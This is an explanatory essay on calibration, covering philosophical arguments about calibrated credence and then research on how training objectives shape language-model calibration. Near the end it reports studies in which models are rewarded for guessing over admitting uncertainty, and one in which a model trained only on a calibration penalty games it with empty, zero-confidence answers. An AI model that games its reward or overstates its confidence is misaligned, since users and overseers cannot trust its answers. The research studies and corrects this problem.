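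Even if calibration is the goal, it is unclear why a reasonable person must keep perfect calibration possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a choice between £99 for certain and a gamble that pays either £100 or nothing. Someone who takes the £99 gives up any chance of the best outcome, and nobody thinks her irrational. A person might likewise prefer credences that are sure to be nearly calibrated over ones that could be perfectly or terribly calibrated.

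Van Fraassen's main evidence that calibration is the right goal is a small theorem. A forecaster who sorts days into classes, knows how often it rains in each class, and each morning announces the frequency for that day's class will be perfectly calibrated if the days she meets are representative. But the theorem holds however coarse the classes are. Forecaster A, who said 50% every day, put all days into a single class and got its frequency exactly right. Van Fraassen accepts that forecasts should also be informative, and he compares this to wanting scientific theories to be bold as well as true. On his view, A is like someone who avoids false beliefs by believing only very safe claims.

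### Accuracy as the aim

In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce replaces calibration with accuracy as the epistemic goal, calling accuracy "the one epistemic value about which there can be no serious dispute". He uses a decomposition of the Brier score into calibration and discrimination to argue that each is valuable only in the right combination with the other. Someone who gives 50% to every proposition and also to its negation is perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of those propositions are true, but these credences don't separate truths from falsehoods at all. Someone who is certain of every falsehood and gives every truth a credence of zero separates them perfectly, but has the least accurate credences possible.

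Accuracy also supports the laws of probability without van Fraassen's rule about possible perfection. For example, someone might be 70% confident that a coin will land heads and 60% confident that it will land tails. Adding up the squared gaps between her credences and the truth gives a penalty of 0.45 if it lands heads (0.3² + 0.6²) and 0.65 if it lands tails. If she had held 55% and 45%, the penalties would have been 0.405 and 0.605. The second pair is more accurate however the coin lands, and she can work this out before the toss. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, others are closer to the truth in every possible case.

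Calibration still has a role in Joyce's account of what a credence is. He asks what being 70% confident of something could mean unless you are committed to thinking that about 70% of propositions with the same evidential profile are true. A forecaster who says the chance of rain is 20% but expects rain on only 5% of such days doesn't seem to have a credence of 20%. But this commitment concerns what she expects, so she can meet it and still be badly miscalibrated.

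Joyce treats a scoring rule as a tool for third parties to evaluate credences, and he says a believer with a poor score may still have incentives to hold beliefs far from the ideal. The forecaster who has convinced herself of the channel's figures is one such believer. Her credences are worse than they could be from a purely epistemic point of view, but that does not settle whether epistemic norms have authority over her.

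Some philosophers doubt that even accuracy is an epistemic ideal. *Should You Believe the Truth?* points out that each of us fails to believe some truth, and that it is then also true that we don't believe it. If we ought to believe every truth about the world as it is, we ought to believe both. But anyone who did would have a false belief about their own mind, because they would believe the first truth and also believe that they don't believe it. The puzzle arises only for beliefs about one's own beliefs, including ordinary ones such as whether one is secretive, so it doesn't affect a forecaster's credences about rain.

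### Reliable birdwatching

Calibration seems better suited than accuracy to one job, which is measuring the reliability of a process that produces credences. Many philosophers think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and measure a process's reliability by the share of its beliefs that are true. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn asks what reliability means for credences. He imagines a birdwatcher who becomes 95% confident that there is a blue jay in a tree when she sees a patch of blue, and is right 95% of the time. When she sees a patch of red, she becomes 70% confident that there is a cardinal, and is right 70% of the time, because berries are red too. A timid colleague sees the same blue patches but is only 60% confident of a blue jay.

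| Process | Credence | Share true | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Cardinal | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Timid blue jay | 60% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

The Brier score ranks the timid colleague above the cardinal watcher. Dunn thinks this is the wrong ranking for reliability, because 70% is the watcher's best credence in response to a red patch, whereas the timid colleague could easily improve by being more confident. Calibration error reverses the ranking, so Dunn identifies the reliability of a process with its calibration.

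Alvin Goldman, the best-known defender of reliability theories, had rejected this idea because calibration is so easy to achieve. If 70% of the propositions a person has opinions about happen to be true, she can become perfectly calibrated by assigning each a credence of 70%. Dunn replies that reliability also depends on the credences a process would produce in similar circumstances. If the 70% figure is a coincidence, it won't hold for her next batch of opinions.

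This answer doesn't cover someone who gives 50% to every claim and to its negation, since she will be calibrated in any circumstances. Dunn accepts that she is perfectly reliable. He compares her to a person who sees a tiger running towards them and concludes only that there either is or isn't a tiger there. That belief will get the person into trouble, but not because it is unreliable.

Dunn makes a similar concession about two ways of diagnosing broken fingers. One gives every swollen finger a 70% chance of being broken. The other also takes pain into account, giving 90% to the very painful fingers and 50% to the rest. Both can be perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would prefer the second. Dunn says it is better in what he calls refinement, which differs from calibration and corresponds to discrimination.

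He then faces the question of why anyone should care about reliability defined this way. One of his answers is that people care whether credences are justified. A juror may want to know whether a witness is justified in being 60% sure that the attacker had brown hair, and an account that favoured extreme credences would count modest ones like the witness's as poorly justified. *What is justified credence?* objects that this answer leaves the value of justification unexplained, and derives the same verdicts from accuracy. On its account, a credence is justified if, given everything the person has to go on, no other credence has a noticeably better expected accuracy. The birdwatcher looking at a red patch is therefore justified in a credence of 70%. Calibration then matters because people who make the most accurate use of their evidence end up calibrated, and it needs no value of its own.

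### Calibration without knowledge

Forecaster A was calibrated while knowing only that half of all days are rainy, and even that knowledge is unnecessary. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't be sure of being calibrated because, as *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains, an opponent who sees each forecast can make it rain if and only if the forecast is below 50%.

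The forecaster can avoid this by tossing a fair coin, for instance to choose between announcing 30% and 60%, so long as her opponent has to choose the weather before seeing how the coin lands. *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proves that a forecaster who can randomise can bring her announced probabilities as close as she likes to the frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that this works even when she is forecasting the behaviour of an opponent. Vovk strengthened the result to cover any statistical test of the forecasts.

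One such procedure requires only a record of how often it has rained after each number the forecaster might announce. If some number has been about right so far, she announces it again. If none has, some number must have been too low and the next one up too high, because 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low. She chooses between those two by tossing a suitably weighted coin. Whether or not it rains, the result will on average reduce one error about as much as it increases the other, so neither keeps growing in proportion to the number of forecasts.

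She learns nothing about the weather by doing this, and Foster and Hart (2023) say the result casts some doubt on calibration as a test of forecasts. A record of good calibration is therefore poor evidence of expertise, and it would be strange if the ultimate aim of belief were something a person could achieve by tossing coins. The theorem is about announcements, though. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 30% or 60% doesn't become 60% confident of rain because of the toss, so she can hardly use this method to calibrate her beliefs.

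### Being certain that you are calibrated

A believer can be sure of being calibrated in another way, at least in her own view. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who is coherent, meaning that her credences obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's weather before she forecasts the next day's. Choose any set of test days, such as those on which she puts the chance of rain at about 30%, or those that follow a rainy day, as long as you decide whether to include each day before its weather is known. Dawid proves that if the test days go on forever, she gives a probability of 1 that the gap between her average forecast for the test days so far and the share of them on which it rained will shrink to zero.

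The reason is that each forecast already takes into account everything she knows. She therefore expects her next forecast to be neither too high nor too low on average, whatever her past errors were. Over a long enough run her errors average out, like a gambler's wins and losses in a fair game. This depends on the feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that without it a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she regards them as independent.

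Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and that over many days 80% of the maxima exceed it. An observer would say she is obviously guessing too low. But if she is coherent, she regarded those outcomes as independent tosses of a fair coin, and she has already considered her record when she names tomorrow's figure. Dawid says that if she then adjusts the figure because of that record, she is being incoherent. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible forecaster would be certain that she was calibrated. He concludes that people should treat their own credences as they treat a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which they use while it works and modify when it doesn't.

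Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, was less troubled. He pointed out that coherence is a very mild requirement, satisfied even by someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster has settled in advance how she would respond to every possible observation and discovery, which no human being could do. An actual forecaster who finds that her temperature forecasts run low can conclude that she never had such a complete set of credences, and correct herself.

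Oakes (1985) proved that no credences guarantee calibration. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, proves a stronger result by imagining two players who take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days. On each of her turns, the second player makes it snow if the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, until the average error on one kind of day reaches 25 percentage points. Whatever the first player does in between, the second can spoil the forecaster's calibration infinitely many times. So the sequences on which any given forecaster is calibrated form a set that is negligibly small in the topological sense. A coherent forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated, even though in this sense she typically will not be.

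The main question is whether this measure of size is relevant to what a forecaster should expect. Her own credences give the hostile sequences a total probability of zero, and the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. Belot can reply that citing her own credences in their defence is circular. A related dispute is whether such forecasters should be certain of converging on the truth. *Pride and Probability* finds that success is typical in Belot's sense for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems where it isn't. According to *Deceptive Credences* (2020), Adam Elga answered Belot by dropping a technical assumption about how probabilities add up over infinitely many cases, without which some forecasters avoid the excessive confidence.

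Someone who wants to be calibrated has to check her record, because neither coherence nor confidence that she is calibrated will make her so. But Belot himself calls calibration in the infinite long run remote from practical questions, and a forecaster who doesn't already want to be calibrated still needs to know what calibration would do for her in the near term.

### Two bets

Forecasters B and C sort days in the same way, and the outcome they favour each day happens 90% of the time. B is 90% confident of it and C is certain. Suppose a bookmaker offers each of them a daily bet on their favoured outcome, in which they gain 1 if they win and lose 1 if they don't. Both accept, and both gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a day on average, so C's overconfidence doesn't reduce C's winnings.

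Now suppose they still gain 1 when they win but lose 19 when they don't. The bet is worth taking only for someone more than 95% confident of winning, because breaking even requires winning 19 times out of 20. B declines and so gains and loses nothing. C sees no chance of losing, so C accepts and loses an average of 1 a day (0.9 − 0.1 × 19), or 100 over 100 days.

A bet that gains 1 or loses *L* is worth accepting if one's credence exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). B and C accept the same bets until *L* reaches 9, where this threshold is 90%. When *L* is larger, C accepts bets that B rightly declines. Miscalibration does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between a person's credence and the actual frequency.

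The same holds for the channel's viewers. Suppose a café owner can spend $10 on covering her terrace, and rain on an uncovered terrace would do $100 of damage. If she believes a forecast of 20%, she expects $20 of damage and puts up the cover. But the actual frequency of rain is 5.5%, so she should expect only $5.50 of damage, and she wastes an average of $4.50 each time. If the cover cost $3, she should put it up at either probability, and if it cost $30, she should leave it off at either. The channel's error harms only people for whom protection costs between 5.5% and 20% of the damage it would prevent.

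Calibration also gives a bettor some protection against bad bets, however little she knows. If it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, a bet that looks favourable at 70% is favourable over those days. Forecaster A, who knows only the average, would decline the bet that ruins C. In this case A does better than C, who knows more but is overconfident, though A can hardly make money.

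Calibration doesn't protect a bettor from losses if someone who knows more chooses when to offer the bets. Suppose a bookmaker who has seen B's forecasts offers A a bet that gains 1.5 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, but only on days when B forecasts a 10% chance of rain. Because A's forecast is 50%, A expects to gain 0.25 a bet. But it rains on only a tenth of those days, so A loses an average of 0.75 a bet while remaining perfectly calibrated over all 100 days. Anyone who bets, trades or negotiates against better-informed people needs discrimination as well as calibration.

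### From one threshold to many

Few people know in advance which thresholds they will face. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) developed a way of comparing forecasters that covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two options.

Suppose that getting wet would cost you 1 and that carrying an umbrella costs *c*, somewhere between 0 and 1. With a credence of *r* in rain you should carry it if *r* is greater than *c*. Compare your result with that of someone who knew what the weather would be:

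- If it rains and you have no umbrella, you lose 1 where she would have paid *c*, so your mistake costs 1 − *c*. This happens whenever *c* is above *r*.
- If it stays dry and you have an umbrella, you have wasted *c*. This happens whenever *c* is below *r*.

If every cost from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average loss on a rainy day is the integral of 1 − *c* from *r* to 1, which is (1 − *r*)²/2. On a dry day it is the integral of *c* from 0 to *r*, which is *r*²/2. Each is half the Brier score's penalty for that day. A forecaster's Brier score is therefore twice her average loss from mistakes in decisions whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

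On these assumptions A loses 0.125 per decision, B 0.045 and C 0.050. C's miscalibration costs half a cent per dollar at stake, all of it from umbrellas that cost less than 10 cents or more than 90. A loses 8 cents more per dollar than B because of its lack of discrimination. So for a person whose ordinary decisions are spread over the whole range of costs, learning to tell wet days from dry ones is worth far more than correcting C's degree of overconfidence.

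Other proper scoring rules correspond to other mixtures of thresholds. If *w*(*c*) is the weight on decisions with threshold *c*, the penalty on a rainy day is the integral of (1 − *c*)*w*(*c*) from *r* to 1. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) gives the logarithmic score. The second weight grows without limit as *c* approaches 0 or 1, which is why C's logarithmic penalty is so large. The logarithmic score is the right one for somebody who often has to decide whether to risk a great deal on something almost certain.

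Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses Schervish's theorem to connect accuracy with practical success. He argues that a practically rational person will measure the expected loss from her credences with a strictly proper scoring rule, and that the right rule for her depends on the decisions she expects to face. Joyce, as *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* notes, instead holds that the constraints on measures of accuracy are purely epistemic and don't depend on anyone's interests.

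Levinstein's approach explains what is wrong with minimising the plain gap between credence and truth instead of the squared one, which the appeal to an aim of truth left unexplained. In Joyce's example of a fair die, someone who minimised the plain gap would expect to do better by being certain, of each of the six faces, that it won't come up. If credences are for guiding choices, this is a bad policy on any mixture of thresholds, because she would bet her house against each face and be sure to lose it.

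The approach also limits how much calibration a person needs. The score is strictly proper only if she gives some weight to thresholds in every range. Someone who will only make even bets has one threshold, at 50%, so whether she is 60% or 99% confident makes no practical difference to her. Deciding how much to do requires better calibration than deciding whether to do something. A baker deciding how many loaves to make has a threshold for each loaf, so even a slightly wrong credence about tomorrow's customers is likely to change what she does.

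### Who has the reason, and how strong it is

People have the strongest instrumental reasons to be calibrated when they take large risks at long odds, such as when an insurer prices flood cover or an engineer decides whether a bridge is safe enough to open. The probability thresholds for their decisions are close to 0 or 1, where a small error in confidence can change the decision and a mistake has very serious consequences. An engineer who is certain the bridge is safe when she should be 99% confident will accept a danger that she ought to pay to remove.

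Forecasters who publish numbers for strangers also have a strong reason to be calibrated if they want to help their readers, because they can't know each reader's threshold. If a forecaster says 20% when the frequency is 5.5%, every reader whose threshold lies between the two is worse off for believing her, and a large enough audience will include some of these readers. Any reader without better information can take a calibrated forecast at face value. This is true even of forecasts from Foster and Vohra's coin-tossing procedure, although they may be no more useful than A's.

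The reason weakens if the readers keep records. Dawid mentions a common suggestion that consumers should correct a poorly calibrated forecaster's numbers before using them, for example by reading her 30% as 20% if her 30% forecasts come true 20% of the time. Anyone who knows C's record can recover B's forecasts by reading 100% as 90% and 0% as 10%, but nobody can recover them from A's. A miscalibrated expert with a long, stable record may therefore be nearly as useful as a calibrated one if someone else makes the final decision. When she decides for herself, she gets this benefit only by correcting her own confidence, and then she is no longer miscalibrated.

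Most people have weaker reasons to be calibrated. They choose whether to take a coat or which queue to join, and usually their credence is far from the threshold at which they would choose differently, or little depends on the answer. Their reason is strengthened by the fact that they form credences about coats and mortgages in the same way. A habit of overconfidence that does no harm for years may lose someone a lot of money when they guarantee a friend's loan. This is Kornblith's argument about toasters applied to degrees of confidence, and it has the same limit. Apart from the value of the habit, nobody has a practical reason to correct a credence that will never guide a choice.

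Some goals give a reason to be miscalibrated. Imagine an entrepreneur whose business has a 20% chance of succeeding if she believes that figure, but a 30% chance if she believes it is 60%, because she will work harder and give up later. If she wants the business to succeed, she has a reason to be overconfident. But the same belief harms her when she uses it to choose between options. For example, if she is deciding whether to put her savings into the business, she will accept terms that would be reasonable at 60% but are terrible at 30%.

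Persuasion is different because it depends on the confidence a person shows. A salesman who thinks his product has a 50% chance of lasting five years can tell customers he is sure it will. His goal gives him a reason to misreport his credence, not to change it, and he may need the 50% figure to decide how long a guarantee to offer. He has a reason to be overconfident himself only if customers can tell when he doesn't believe what he says. One proposed explanation of how overconfidence evolved is that people can detect this kind of insincerity. Similarly, the forecaster who believes the channel's figures has an employer who needs her to say 20%, and believing it helps her only if she would otherwise say it unconvincingly or feel worse about saying it.

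## How the training objective affects calibration in language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Researchers train it by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a score called the training objective. By training copies of one model on different objectives, they can see which ones produce calibration. A similar experiment isn't possible with a human forecaster, because she can't repeat her education under a different grading system.

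OpenAI published an early result on how training affects calibration in its 2023 report on GPT-4. It gave the model multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence in an answer by the probability it assigned to that answer's letter (A, B, C or D). The charts, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the base model, which was trained only to predict text, was well calibrated. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. It isn't obvious why learning to predict text would produce good calibration, so that result needs explaining as much as the later decline.

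### An easy way to reduce the loss

Developers train a base model by showing it text and adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each word that actually came next. The objective, called cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of that probability, which is the logarithmic score applied to words instead of weather forecasts. Because this score is proper, a model that gave every word its true probability would have the lowest possible expected loss and would also be calibrated. But no real model comes close to that ideal, and a model could fall short by being overconfident.

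*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains calibration without assuming that the model is close to ideal. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to each of a large group of claims, of which only 60% are true. Its average logarithmic loss on them is 0.696. If it assigned 60% instead, the loss would be 0.673. This improvement requires no further knowledge of the subject, only changing 70% to 60%.

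A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its probabilities would reduce its expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule. Consider the claims to which it assigns a probability of 70%. If 70% of them are true, no other number would score better for that group, by the definition of a strictly proper scoring rule. If a different share is true, replacing 70% with that share reduces the loss.

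Such a relabelling could improve the forecasts of Forecaster C, who is overconfident, but not those of Forecaster A, who says 50% every day and has a Brier score much worse than C's. So calibration only means that a model can't improve further by relabelling its forecasts.

Real models are only roughly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They consider only gentle relabellings, in which the correction changes by at most one percentage point when the forecast changes by one. Let *G* be the most that such a relabelling could reduce the Brier score, and let *E* be the model's calibration error on a measure suited to gentle corrections. Then

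*E*² ≤ *G* ≤ 2*E*.

For instance, if no gentle relabelling can reduce the score by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for cross-entropy.

These theorems apply to any predictor, but they don't guarantee that training will produce one whose loss can't easily be reduced further. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve of probabilities to data. Two kinds of item are equally common. The first has values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the second from −1 to 3. The correct probability that an item is of the second kind is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. An S-shaped curve can't stay flat in the middle and then jump, so even the best-fitting curve is miscalibrated. Relabelling its probabilities would reduce the loss, but logistic regression can't produce the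 relabelled curve.

Neural networks with many layers are more flexible, since a few extra layers could perform any gentle relabelling. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture, in what they call an informal and speculative idea, that ordinary training finds the easy reductions in loss from such relabelling before it ends. They prove that a procedure that finds the best trade-off between low loss and low complexity will produce a nearly calibrated model, provided that relabelling adds little complexity. It is not known whether the ordinary training of networks amounts to such a procedure.

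Calibration also depends on the loss on new data. Some older image classifiers were badly calibrated because their developers trained them on small datasets until the classifiers fitted the examples almost perfectly. That reduced the loss on those examples but not on new images. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text is nearly the same as their loss on the training text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) adds that language-model developers watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Developers of classifiers care more about accuracy, and often continue training even as the loss on new images gets worse.

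### From words to answers

A model can be calibrated about the next word without being calibrated about its answers. If asked for the capital of France, it might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probabilities of the individual words don't directly show how confident it is in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore ask a model the same question 50 times and group the replies by meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies amount to Paris, its confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is calibrated if its most common answer is right about 70% of the time on questions where that answer has a 70% share.

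Their explanation of why a base model might be calibrated in this sense has three steps, and they have fully proved only the first:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated about its answers if and only if no adjustment of a certain kind would reduce its cross-entropy loss. An example is "whenever the most common answer has a 70% share, make every wording of that answer less likely".
2. Training on text leaves no such adjustment unmade if the adjustment is easy for the model to learn. This is a conjecture, although Nakkiran and other researchers had already proved a weaker result of the same sort.
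3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its own answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to such a model could carry out the adjustment, provided the model can also keep its prediction up to date as it writes. They don't prove that training would find it.

The third step is needed because a model writes one word at a time. To make Paris a less likely answer, it has to start by changing the probabilities of opening words such as "It's" and "The", so it has to estimate which answers are likely to follow each opening. It doesn't have to be able to determine whether Paris is the right answer.

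If this explanation is correct, base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately. They may not be calibrated when they reason step by step, because then they can't predict their answer in advance. The explanation gives no reason to expect calibration after training on an objective that isn't a proper scoring rule.

### What 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The four question sets covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, trivia, and factual questions chosen for their difficulty. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning.

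Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. A model that gets most questions wrong can still be calibrated if its answers vary enough from one attempt to the next. Earlier studies had found that larger models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration did not improve with size on these open-ended questions.

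Many models were overconfident after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second had also been trained to imitate example answers, again by minimising cross-entropy. The third had then been through preference training, which makes a model favour the better of two answers, and it was much worse calibrated than the other two. Post-training as such therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, since the second version had been through it too. However, this is only one family of models, and preference training also uses different data, so the objective wasn't the only thing that changed.

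Step-by-step reasoning also worsened the calibration of base models, which became underconfident on mathematics problems. On the school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead. If 30 of 50 attempts arrive at 18 and the other 20 go wrong in different ways, the model's confidence in 18 is only 60%, although 18 is almost certainly correct. The same base models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself doesn't make them underconfident. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on the competition problems.

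Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the idea that calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers. They attached small add-ons to five Qwen base models and trained the add-ons to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted these answers well, the model was usually well calibrated. This correlation is only suggestive, since it comes from five models and three styles of answer on one set of questions. But it is more striking because the add-ons learned nothing about which answers were right.

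Even if the explanation is right, it only predicts that a model's confidence will match the text it learned from. If most writers repeat a popular misconception, a good predictor of text will repeat it too. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory therefore allows base models to be miscalibrated on questions about such misconceptions.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that is calibrated in a weak sense must state some falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the model's training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text very badly, because people often state birthdays in what they write.

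Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, study calibration in another sense, which is whether a model's outputs have the right frequencies when someone requests random numbers from a given distribution. Models are usually bad at this, and neither text prediction nor the usual post-training rewards it. Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models on such requests, in one version by minimising cross-entropy on random draws. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four, even for kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data, although some of the models became worse at arithmetic. Cross-entropy can therefore teach a model to match these frequencies, even though ordinary training leaves it bad at doing so.

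### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers often train models further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In the simplest scheme, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" also scores 0. A guess therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a given person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

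Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular public tests of language models and found that nine mark answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". This scoring rewards guessing, so a developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to build a model that guesses.

This reward has no direct effect on stated confidence, the probability that a model reports along with its answer. A right answer earns 1 whether the model reports 10% or 100%. Stated confidence is usually too high. The reward can explain why training doesn't correct this, but it can't by itself explain what causes it.

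Rewarding correct answers affects how a model's answers vary when someone repeats the question. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, so it earns more reward. Anyone who measured its confidence by repeating the question would conclude that it was certain of an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong. This fits the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in many assistants.

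Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer with a chance *p* of being right then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. With a penalty of 9, an answer that is 95% likely to be right earns 0.5 on average, while one that is 80% likely to be right loses 1.

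This is the same calculation as for the bets offered to forecasters B and C, and a single threshold again tests very little. A model could do well at a 90% threshold by telling near-certain answers from the rest, without distinguishing a 20% chance from an 80% chance. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each question and checking the model's behaviour at several thresholds. They want developers to add this to the main existing tests, because a separate honesty test would have little influence if the others still rewarded guessing.

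### Paying for honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) uses a reward that depends on the model's stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for *q*. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

It might seem that a model could do well under this scheme by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them, since its confidence would then be perfectly calibrated. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being right. The expected Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so the expected reward is

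*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best confidence to report is *p*, the probability that the answer is right, which earns *p*² on average. Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.36 on average by reporting 60% and only 0.20 by reporting 100%. An honest report on an answer with a 40% chance earns 0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing. But the incentive to try is weak on very hard questions, since an answer with a 10% chance earns only 0.01.

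This reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, which keeps the same ratio as in their proposal, and the model answers whenever *q* is above *t*. Averaging these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use, so their reward tests the model at every threshold at once. The Brier score is likewise twice the loss from umbrella decisions, averaged over every level of inconvenience in carrying the umbrella.

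A logarithmic penalty also makes honest confidence the best policy for any given answer, but it can make a bad answer score higher than a good one. With confidence *q*, a right answer scores 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one scores ln(1 − *q*). An answer that is 50% likely to be right, given with honest confidence, scores 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, which beats any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Making right answers worth more narrows this range but never removes it. The Brier penalty avoids the problem because it never exceeds 1.

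Damani and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial task. A model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier penalty, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. The problem didn't appear on real questions, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic penalty and 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

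Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correct answers. It began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. They could prevent this by applying the penalty only to the part of the output where the model assesses and states its confidence. A model trained only for calibration can meet that objective without any knowledge of its subject, like the forecaster who tosses coins to stay calibrated.

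### What the new reward achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete information. It wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally its confidence. They then tested it on the original task and six others it hadn't trained on. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy.

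| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

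The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, even though Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually calibrated when they answer immediately and confidence is measured by asking the question repeatedly. These findings are compatible because a stated confidence is just more text, and predicting what people write doesn't require a model to report how often its own answers are right.

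Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration holds only for the tasks the model wasn't trained on. On the trained task, rewarding only correct answers reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. The model nearly always gave its confidence as 90% to 100%, and its accuracy rose towards that range. On the new tasks, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

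A model that is always highly confident can also look calibrated by luck. All the models answered about 90% of one set of common-sense questions correctly, so their usual stated confidence of 85% to 100% matched their accuracy.

The Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error on the trained task and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also halved the base model's calibration error on the new tasks, but the remaining gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. Training made the model much less confident, but when it gave different answers to the same new question on different attempts, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, even though at most one of the answers could be correct.

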